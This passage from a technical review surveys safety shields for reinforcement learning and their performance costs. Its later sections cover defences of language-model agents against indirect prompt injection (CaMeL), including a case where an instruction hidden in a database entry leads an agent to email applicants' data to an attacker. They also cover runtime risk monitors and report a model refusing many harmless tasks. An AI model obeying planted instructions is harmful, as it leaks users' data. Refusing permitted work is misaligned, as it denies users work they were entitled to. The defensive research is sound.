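A program that repeatedly enlarges what a shield permits can also wrongly judge actions safe if it uses the same data to select them and to check them. Suppose a robot tests 100 bridges, each with a 5% risk of collapse per crossing, and accepts a bridge after 59 crossings without an accident. Each bridge has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing, so the test is fairly strict for a single bridge. But about five of the 100 will pass by luck, and the program will add them to its safe set. Checking them against the same crossings would not reveal the mistake, but 59 new crossings of each probably would.

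*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) builds this precaution into a shield. A set counts as safe if, from every state in it, some policy keeps the system inside for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The program uses one batch of data to propose a larger set and a separate batch to test it, and changes the shield only if the proposed set passes.

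The test uses a low estimate of the chance that an action keeps the system in the set:

$$\hat{\theta}^{\top}\phi(x,u) - \beta\,\sigma(x,u)$$

Here $\phi(x,u)$ is a list of numbers that describes state $x$ and action $u$, and $\hat{\theta}$ contains the weights that best fit the data. The margin $\sigma$ is larger where there are few similar observations, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the test is. If every combination of state and action has its own weight, $\sigma$ is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ tries of that combination, so quadrupling the data roughly halves the margin. With shared weights, data about one state can reduce the margin for similar states, provided that the description $\phi$ determines how the system behaves.

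Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $\eta$, the test doesn't pass an unsafe set. But if $\eta$ is 95% and only one proposal in ten passes, up to half of those that pass could still be unsafe. The chance of at least one mistake grows with each update and could reach 40% after ten updates. A designer who wants 95% confidence in the whole series needs a stricter test each time, and therefore more data.

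Each update needs new test data, which the program must collect with a fixed policy. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the argument fails if this policy adapts to the current shield or to what the agent has learned. The latest shield therefore can't protect the test runs, even though they must visit states outside the old safe set before the method can show that a larger area is safe. The method also needs an initial safe set from another source.

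The shield was tested on a version of MountainCar, in which a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Two learning methods, one that uses a neural network (DQN) and a simpler one (SARSA), each ran 30 times with the shield and 30 times without it.

| Method | Runs with no unsafe step | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
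| DQN, shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA, no shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA, shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The shield prevented every unsafe step. It helped one method reach the goal but slightly hindered the other. The car's motion has no random element, so the test doesn't show how the shield handles unlikely accidents. Hashimoto and colleagues also tuned the margin by hand rather than setting it from the theory, so the proven confidence level doesn't apply to these results.

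### Bounding harm over many theories

An interval represents uncertainty about a single probability, whereas *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses uncertainty about the whole model. The paper's long-term aim is a check that could reject dangerous actions by a powerful AI system, but the mathematics applies to any planner. The method starts with a list of theories about the world and a probability for each, then updates these probabilities as evidence arrives.

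Suppose a robot has three theories about a slope.

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Risk of a fall on each move |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 70% | 1% |
| Damp | 25% | 5% |
| Icy | 5% | 40% |

The average risk is about 4%, so a planner with a limit of 10% per move would go ahead. But if the slope is icy, the real risk is about 40%. Bengio and colleagues replace the average with the highest risk under any theory that is still plausible.

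The planner sorts theories from most to least probable and treats a theory as plausible if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $\delta$ be the acceptable chance of error. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's original probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true risk never exceeds the highest risk under any plausible theory, even if earlier actions affect what the planner observes.

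If the three theories were equally likely at first and $\delta$ is 5%, then $\alpha$ must be below 1/60, or about 1.7%. The icy theory has a probability of 5%, so the planner keeps it and the bound is 40%. After three more moves without a fall, its probability drops to about 1.2%. The planner can then discard it, and the bound falls to 5%.

But a planner with a limit of 10% would never make those three moves, so it would have to get the evidence from another source, such as a different robot. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, so that the system can learn without taking the risk itself.

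For rare accidents, the bound tightens far more slowly. Suppose there are only two theories, equally likely at first, which put the probability of a slip at one in a million and one in a hundred million. With $\delta$ at 5%, the planner needs about 3.7 million moves without a slip to discard the more dangerous theory. Hoeffding's inequality would require many more, but the planner needs fewer only because it assumes that one of the two theories is correct. If neither is, the guarantee doesn't apply.

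Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a game in which an agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times. Each action has an unknown average reward, and any single reward that is too high causes an explosion, so the actions with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards. To limit the chance of error to 5%, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.00005. A value that small keeps almost every theory that the evidence hasn't practically ruled out.

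Over 10,000 games, a check with a very low $\alpha$ rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the check rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as using the average risk, sometimes slightly better or worse. In this game, the settings strict enough for the guarantee therefore blocked too many actions to be useful. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this excess caution as an unsolved problem.

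Their check also limits the risk of each action, not of the whole game. They calculate that with a 10% risk per action, about 93% of 25-action games would end in an explosion.

### When the environment changes

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the true probabilities stay the same. If they change, old data can give a shield a narrow but wrong estimate of the risk. Suppose a robot has slipped on 1% of 10,000 moves, and then rain raises the probability of slipping to 10%. After another 1,000 moves, the combined frequency is about 1.8%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval from 0.5% to 3.1%, which excludes the current 10%.

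Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, tested a shield for changing environments on simulated robots. The robots had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects and drive in circles without entering forbidden areas. Gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia changed between episodes, and the shield could not measure any of them directly.

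The shield predicts the next state as a weighted sum of standard patterns of motion:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

Neural networks learn the patterns $g_i$ in advance. During an episode, the program only has to find the weights $b_i$ that best fit the most recent moves. This calculation is quick, so the predictions can adapt to a slippery floor without retraining any network.

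For each of several actions proposed by the policy, the shield predicts how far the robot would be from danger and subtracts a margin for prediction error. The margin comes from adaptive conformal inference, the method Moss and colleagues used to move their threshold. Here it compares predictions with what the robot does. An action with a predicted distance of 0.3 passes when the margin is 0.2, but fails if recent errors double the margin to 0.4. When every action fails, the shield takes the one with the best score.

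Kwon and colleagues trained the robots with the physical parameters set between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. They combined the shield with a training method that discourages unsafe actions. The combination kept violations low and rewards high in all the tasks. The comparison methods usually did well on only one of the two, even though they received the true parameters. The check slowed episodes by about 5% to 45%.

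The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. It says that the share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta + \bar{\epsilon}\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is how often the prediction error exceeds its margin and $\bar{\epsilon}$ allows for times when the shield finds no safe action. Kwon and colleagues set $\delta$ to 2%. Even if there is always a safe action, that permits 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. If there is none 10% of the time, the bound rises to almost 12%. The proof also assumes that the margins remain accurate after the environment changes, which is the main thing a user would want to know.

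The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead because prediction errors grow with distance. It could therefore miss later dangers, as the short lookaheads did in crossroads. The parameters stayed fixed within each test episode, so the tests didn't cover changes such as rain starting halfway through a journey. Kwon and colleagues haven't yet tried the shield on a physical robot, and they warn that users may trust it too much in conditions that the original training data didn't cover.

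## How much performance a restriction costs

A robot under a safety restriction may perform worse for three reasons. Avoiding accidents may mean giving up the quickest plans, the restriction may block more than safety requires, or the designer may have to guard against dangers that better data would rule out. Eastwood and colleagues attribute the loss to the restriction, saying that permitting only actions proved safe can significantly hamper performance. But comparing a restricted robot with an unrestricted one shows only the total loss from all three.

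### Three parts of the loss

Let $V_{\text{free}}$ be the average reward of the best policy with no safety requirement, and $V_{\text{safe}}$ that of the best policy that meets the requirement. Let $V_{\text{perm}}$ be the reward of the best policy that the restriction permits when the designer knows the true model, and $V_{\text{data}}$ the same figure when the designer has only the available data. Then

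$$V_{\text{free}} - V_{\text{data}} = \underbrace{(V_{\text{free}} - V_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{safety requirement}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{safe}} - V_{\text{perm}})}_{\text{restriction}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{perm}} - V_{\text{data}})}_{\text{not knowing the model}}$$

In Cliff World, either the safety requirement or the restriction on actions can make the robot take two extra moves. If the robot slips once in a million moves and the risk limit is $10^{-8}$, the requirement causes the extra moves, because the limit rules out the five-move route. This holds at least for a robot that can't choose its route at random. If the slip probability is $10^{-12}$, the five-move route meets the limit, but a classical shield still blocks it, so the restriction causes the extra moves.

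In a third case, a rule that permits any route within the limit replaces the shield, but the designer has only 100,000 recorded moves, none with a slip. Those records can't rule out a slip probability of one in a million. A cautious designer therefore blocks the short route, and the robot takes two extra moves because there is too little data. More data would help only in this case, and a more permissive restriction would help only in the second. In the first, the operator would have to accept more risk.

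The second and third parts can also be negative. If a δ-shield lets the drone take both shortcuts, the drone may earn more than it would under the best policy within the limit, because taking both breaks the limit. A small loss of performance is therefore an advantage of a restriction only if the system also met the requirement.

In the gravity problem, the agent earned 30.35 without a shield, 19.86 with a shield built from the true probabilities, and 8.27 with one built from data. Shielding with the true probabilities therefore lowered the result by about 10.5, and building the shield from data lowered it by about another 11.6. All three policies were learned, not optimal, so these differences also reflect imperfect learning.

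### When a restriction costs nothing

The second part of the loss can be zero. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a sufficiently permissive safety filter, a learning program eventually performs as well as the best policy that never fails. The paper presents this as a correction to the common belief that such filters hinder learning.

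The theorem starts from the largest set of states in which the system can stay safe for ever. An action counts as safe if every state it could lead to is in this set. The theorem then makes these assumptions:

- Every run starts inside the set.
- The rewards are bounded, and neither they nor the way the world responds to actions changes over time.
- The filter is *perfect*, which means that it replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action alone.

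The replacement doesn't have to be a good action, because the program can always propose a better one itself.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the robot carries out when the program proposes $a$ in state $s$. With the filter on, the highest value the program can achieve satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big]\Big\}$$

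If the program tries every possible $a$, the robot carries out every safe action and no others. The maximum over all proposals therefore equals the maximum over safe actions:

$$V(s) = \max_{a \text{ safe}}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big]\Big\}$$

This is the equation for the best policy that never fails. Because the discount factor is below one, it has only one solution, so the two values are equal.

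The program needs no information about the shield, but it must learn with the shield on. The Cliff World robot that shuttled between two squares had planned without the shield, so in one of those squares it kept choosing "right" and moving left. A program trained with the shield on would learn that "right" takes it left from that square, and would eventually try "up" instead. The shield would also have to stay on after training.

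Part of this result was already known. A classical shield never interferes with a perfectly safe policy, so the best such policy is still available. Oh and colleagues add that ordinary learning methods can still find it, and that the argument also works with infinitely many states. The learning method must converge on ordinary problems and explore enough with the filter on. The theorem doesn't cover how long learning takes.

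The theorem also measures loss relative to the best policy that *never* fails, so it covers only the second part of the loss. In windy Cliff World, where every move has a $10^{-12}$ chance of ending in a fall, the only perfectly safe policy is to end the run at the start. A perfect filter loses no performance relative to that policy, but the robot never reaches the goal. An operator whose real risk limit is $10^{-8}$ would count the whole task as lost because of the filter.

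### The Safety Gymnasium tests

Oh and colleagues tested their theory on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot problems. In *Goal*, a small car drives to a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a wall. In *Circle*, the car earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

The two filters both use a recovery policy, a neural network trained in advance to get the car out of danger. The first filter uses a second network to check whether the proposed action is safe. The other filter simulates the action, then runs the recovery policy for up to 100 steps, and accepts the action if the car stops safely. That filter is the backup-policy method with a learned policy instead of simple braking.

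The comparison methods were soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning method set up here to end the run at any violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected cost. Each method ran five times on each task. The filter that simulated the recovery had no violations. The one that relied on a network's estimate had some, but fewer than either comparison method. Both filtered programs ended with rewards at least as high as those of SAC and CPO. In Circle, the program with the simulating filter learned faster and ended with a significantly higher reward than any other method.

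An unfiltered car could drive exactly as the filtered one did, so a filter can't raise the best achievable reward. The gain in Circle must come from the filter's effect on learning. A program that tries to go faster round the circle keeps hitting the wall, and the filter removes those wasted attempts. In Goal, the direct path is often clear, so the filter had fewer wasted attempts to remove and could help less.

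The tests support the theorem less directly than they seem to. SAC lost all future reward when it hit a wall, so it was also learning to be safe, and its reward isn't an estimate of $V_{\text{free}}$. Nobody calculated the best safe policy either, so the experiment can't show whether the restriction reduced performance, only that any reduction was too small to make the filtered programs perform worse than SAC.

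The count of training steps also leaves out the filter's own training. The recovery policy trained for two million steps, while the programs trained for 100,000 on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. Oh and colleagues point out that a designer can reuse one filter for many tasks, so the extra steps matter less the more tasks the designer has.

### Are real filters permissive enough?

A perfect filter is rarely achievable because most methods can't prove that every safe action is safe. Oh and colleagues say that calculating the largest safe set exactly doesn't scale beyond six continuous dimensions. The car's sensors supplied 40 numbers in the Circle task and 72 in the Goal task.

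The theorem's condition is stronger than necessary. A filter doesn't reduce long-run performance if it allows every action of at least one best safe policy. In Cliff World, a filter that closed the whole top row would block many safe moves without slowing the robot. A filter that closed one square on the seven-move route could reduce performance far more, even though it blocked fewer moves.

A filter with a backup policy must block more actions when the backup is less capable. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s on a wide road can brake at 5 m/s² and is approaching a stationary obstacle. If the backup can only brake, the filter must start slowing the car 40 metres from the obstacle. If the backup can also steer, the car could drive around the obstacle at full speed. Leaving steering out of the backup simplifies the proof but makes the car slow down for obstacles it could have avoided by steering.

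A learned filter can block safe actions or allow unsafe ones. Oh and colleagues tried several settings for the filter that relied on a network's judgement, and kept the setting with the highest reward and the fewest violations. On a real robot, that search would involve collisions. The simulating filter avoids such errors only because it can run an accurate simulator before every action. Without an accurate simulator, the designer would have to add a margin, which would bring back the third part of the loss.

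### Limits above zero

The theorem doesn't carry over to a limit such as 1%, because it requires a filter that can determine from the current state alone whether an action is safe. Under a limit strictly between 0 and 1, whether an action is safe can depend on what the policy would do elsewhere. Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can keep every policy within such a limit and also never interfere with a safe one.

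The restriction can still leave performance on a particular task unchanged. In the corridor with a 50% limit on destruction, suppose the left room holds two pieces of gold and the right room holds eight. A shield that permits taking gold only in the right room allows the best safe policy, which collects four pieces on average. A shield that permits it only in the left room is just as safe, but the robot collects one piece on average.

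To choose the better shield, the designer has to know where the gold is. If someone swaps the gold between the rooms, that shield becomes the worse choice, and the agent collects three fewer pieces per run with it. With a limit of zero, the same shield would suit both arrangements. Above zero, the designer can no longer treat safety separately from the task, and so can't build one shield and reuse it.

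### Shields that raise the score

A shield can improve performance when accidents also reduce performance on the task itself. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze and wins by eating all its apples first or by making the other snake crash.

Their shield is a version of the δ-shield that does its calculations during play. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield works out the lowest possible probability of a collision after each turn available at the next crossing, then blocks the turns that are too risky. With a simple learning program and a lookahead of 15 steps, the shielded snake won 96 games out of 100, against 54 for an unshielded one.

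Much of that difference probably comes from the shield's model of both snakes, which the program lacked. The program described each situation only by the distance to the next apple, so it could not learn to avoid the other snake.

A second experiment used a neural network that saw the whole maze and was rewarded for cutting off the opponent. Könighofer and colleagues trained it in four ways, two of which penalized it for every action the shield blocked. They then played 1,000 games with each version, both with and without a shield. The percentages are the collision risks above which the shield blocked an action.

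| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| 1% threshold, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| 50% threshold, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With a shield during play, all four versions won about equally often, and the differences could be due to chance. Training with a shield therefore had little effect on the final result, although it raised rewards during training. Adding a shield to the program trained without one increased its wins from 870 to 913, so the shield helped during play regardless of how the program had trained.

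The programs trained with a shield did much worse when it was removed. They had rarely or never crashed in training, so they hadn't learned what leads to a crash. The penalties helped a little, but not enough. A designer who expects the shield to fail sometimes, perhaps because it can't finish a calculation in time, may prefer a program trained in a simulator without one.

A stricter shield could also make the snake lose games. With a more cautious network, which got no reward for making the opponent crash, a 1% threshold gave slightly lower training rewards than a 50% threshold. The strict shield kept the snake away from any apple with even a slight risk of collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

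The calculations also take time. They took less than one second for lookaheads of up to 17 steps, but the time grew exponentially, and a lookahead of 20 could take about three seconds. A snake that had to wait at each crossing would lose games from the delay alone. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only for systems that can wait.

Other tests show smaller or mixed effects. The MountainCar shield helped one learning method reach the goal more often but not the other. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone, using five learning algorithms. All three kept both systems safe. Replacement did best on average, despite being the simplest, and adding a penalty for triggering the restriction improved performance further.

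In both of those tasks, the system does its job by staying upright or level, so safety and reward hardly conflict. The same is true of Snake, where a crash loses the game. Results like these show that a shield can help when $V_{\text{free}}$ and $V_{\text{safe}}$ are close together, but they provide little evidence about tasks in which the dangerous plan earns more reward.

### Overcautious driving

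A *safety envelope* is a region that a car must keep clear around itself, large enough to avoid a collision whatever other drivers do. In *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, Bernhard and Knoll (2021) say that planners which never violate this envelope drive too cautiously in dense traffic, or freeze because stopping is the only permitted option.

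Suppose every car travels at 20 m/s, and the designer assumes that the car in front may brake at 8 m/s² while the one behind reacts after a second and brakes at 5 m/s². The front car needs 25 metres to stop and the one behind needs 60, so they must be at least 35 metres apart. A car changing lanes needs that distance both ahead and behind, plus about 5 metres for itself, or 75 metres in all. If the gaps in the next lane are 30 metres, the car can never change lanes.

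A human driver would signal, edge across and rely on someone to make room. The envelope doesn't allow for this, because it is based on the worst that every other driver could do. Better predictions of other drivers wouldn't help, since the envelope doesn't use predictions.

Bernhard and Knoll cite studies of real traffic in which people break safe-distance rules for a certain share of the time, and more often in the rush hour. They therefore let the planner do the same, up to a set limit. For a possible future with $n$ steps, of which $k$ violate the envelope, the risk is the average of $k/n$:

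$$\rho = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{k}{n}\right] \le \beta$$

In one example, three possible futures each have a probability of 0.3 and last three steps, with two, zero and one violations respectively. A fourth has a probability of 0.1 and ends in a collision after two steps, one of which violates the envelope. The risk is the expected share of steps that violate the envelope, which is 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.05, or 35%. With $\beta$ at 5%, a car could violate its envelope for three seconds of a one-minute drive.

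The planner is a tree search that maintains a belief about how each other driver behaves and, like CC-POMCP, adjusts a weight on the risk of violating the envelope. A second weight pushes the risk of a collision towards zero. In simulation, the planner did better than the comparison planners, and the time it spent violating the envelope matched the set limit.

A planner can check this limit on violations with far fewer simulated runs than a limit on collisions would need. From 1,000 runs, it can estimate a violation risk of 10% to within two percentage points. Bernhard and Knoll put the human collision probability at about $10^{-7}$, which is too small to estimate from a few thousand runs. But the limit doesn't show how many collisions to expect. It also counts a violation by ten centimetres the same as one by ten metres, and Bernhard and Knoll leave the severity of violations to future work.

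The same formula understates the probability of a collision. In the example, that probability is 10%, but the formula gives 5% because only one of the two steps in that future counts as a collision. A collision after 100 steps would count as only 1% of its run. This doesn't matter when the target is zero, but a designer who set a small positive limit would allow a collision probability far above it.

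The envelope is stricter than the real requirement, which is not to crash. Bernhard and Knoll loosen the envelope to lose less performance, but this gives up its guarantee.

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) attributes premature braking and excessive yielding at junctions without traffic lights to fixed safety filters. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) argues that fixed margins can lead to deadlock even with better predictions, because some uncertainty about the other drivers always remains. It proposes adjusting the margin to the uncertainty about their intentions and making small moves to test how they react. If the car inches forward and the other driver slows down, that reaction provides information that makes the next move safer. This reduces the third part of the loss during the drive.

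### Agents with a plan fixed in advance

Some of the newest measurements come from language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses software tools to use, such as database search or email. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) restricts such an agent before it reads anything untrusted. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of CaMeL, the software also checks each tool call against fixed rules that allow or deny it.

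CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the plan. That text can still affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, or change the data inside a permitted call. If the plan is to email a summary to a colleague, an attacker might corrupt the summary but couldn't make the agent email a stranger. CaMeL treats every document as if an attacker had written it. Like a classical shield, it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.

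CaMeL also rules out some harmless behaviour. For example, a user might ask the agent to do whatever an email from their manager says. The email can't determine the tool calls, so the agent could do this only if its plan already included a branch for the action the email asks for.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test, with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss in performance on AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates parts of a professional task to four specialised ones. On 112 tasks, protecting every agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five language models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

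Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any allow-or-deny rules, so the loss comes from the fixed plan alone. Rules that denied some calls could increase it. The fixed plan lowers performance partly because the model has to write code that handles each tool's output before it has seen any. They had to add a description of the output format to every tool before the agents did reasonably well.

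#### When protected agents work together

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't extend to a group of agents, even if CaMeL protects each one. In one test, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. A database entry contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The first two agents handled the text safely, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, planned an extra email and sent the applicants' details to the attacker.

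Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that such a gap exists in almost any hierarchy of agents with an untrusted source of data. In their remedy, multi-CaMeL, agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, and the receiving agent plans from the instructions alone. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attempted attacks on each model, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The results without CaMeL varied widely by model, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5, and none against GPT-5.5.

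The strongest models therefore lost and gained the least from the restriction. Its value depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. Suppose one task in 100 contains an attack, 1.5% of attacks would succeed without the restriction, and holding the agent to a fixed plan makes it fail an additional 13.4% of its tasks. In 10,000 tasks, the restriction prevents 1.5 successful attacks and causes 1,340 failures. It is worthwhile only if a successful attack is about 900 times as bad as a failed task, which is plausible if the attack leaks customer records but not if it misplaces a calendar entry.

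These figures come from two different benchmarks, and the attacks were fixed in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score doesn't mean it is immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every leading model tested. A guarantee is most useful against such attackers, since the success rate of old attacks is little help in predicting that of new ones.

Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because the test looked like an attack. These refusals can't all have happened in the unprotected setup, where it completed 69% of the tasks, so part of the measured loss may come from the model and not from CaMeL.

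### Estimating the risk during the run

A monitor can instead let the agent choose its own actions and step in only when the estimated risk is too high. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first called Pro2Guard, describes such a system. The monitor reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often one situation leads to another in recorded runs. During a new run, it uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and steps in if that probability falls below a threshold.

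Wang and colleagues tested two monitor responses on a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. The monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the model's instructions. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completed tasks lost per unsafe run prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.63% | 59.38% | |
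| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.1 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.3 |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.4 |

Without the monitor, the percentages of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, so every run seems to have been either unsafe or completed. A perfect monitor would then stop every unsafe run without losing any completed tasks. The actual monitor lost roughly one completed task for each unsafe run it stopped, and at the strictest setting it stopped most of the runs that would have been completed safely.

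Warning the model at a threshold of 0.9 was both safer and more productive than stopping the run at a threshold of 0.5. After a warning, a robot may turn off the stove and carry on with its task, but stopping the run prevents it from finishing. This is also a reason to prefer a shield that offers another action over one that ends the run.

The monitor also gave warnings in a driving simulator, but the early ones weren't very informative because they also occurred on safe runs. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe runs, at 0.5 it raised them on 75%, and at 0.7 on all of them. In one collision scenario, the warning came 0.34 seconds ahead at the lowest threshold and almost 24 seconds ahead at the highest, which would give a driver time to react.

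CaMeL and ProbGuard reduced performance by different amounts, but the losses aren't comparable because the tasks, models and dangers also differed. Their guarantees also differ in kind. CaMeL's guarantee covers one form of attack and holds however often that attack occurs. ProbGuard can monitor any danger the designer can describe, but its risk estimate may be wrong, and the language model may not act on a warning.

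Wang and colleagues give a bound on the estimation error, but it requires at least 185 recorded runs in the driving tests and 530 in the household tests to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. They used 30 runs. Even an error of 0.1 would be far too large for a limit of 1%, let alone $10^{-8}$.

Small samples can also cause false alarms. In the household tests, the monitor adds one imaginary observation to each possible transition, so that events that haven't happened yet don't get a probability of zero. Suppose a situation can lead to two others, one of them unsafe, and the agent has been in it 30 times without the unsafe one following. The monitor gives the unsafe transition a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. If the task takes the agent through that situation four times, the estimated chance of staying safe is about 88%, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 raises the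 alarm. The driving version leaves out the imaginary observations, so it would give the same transition a probability of zero and never warn of it.
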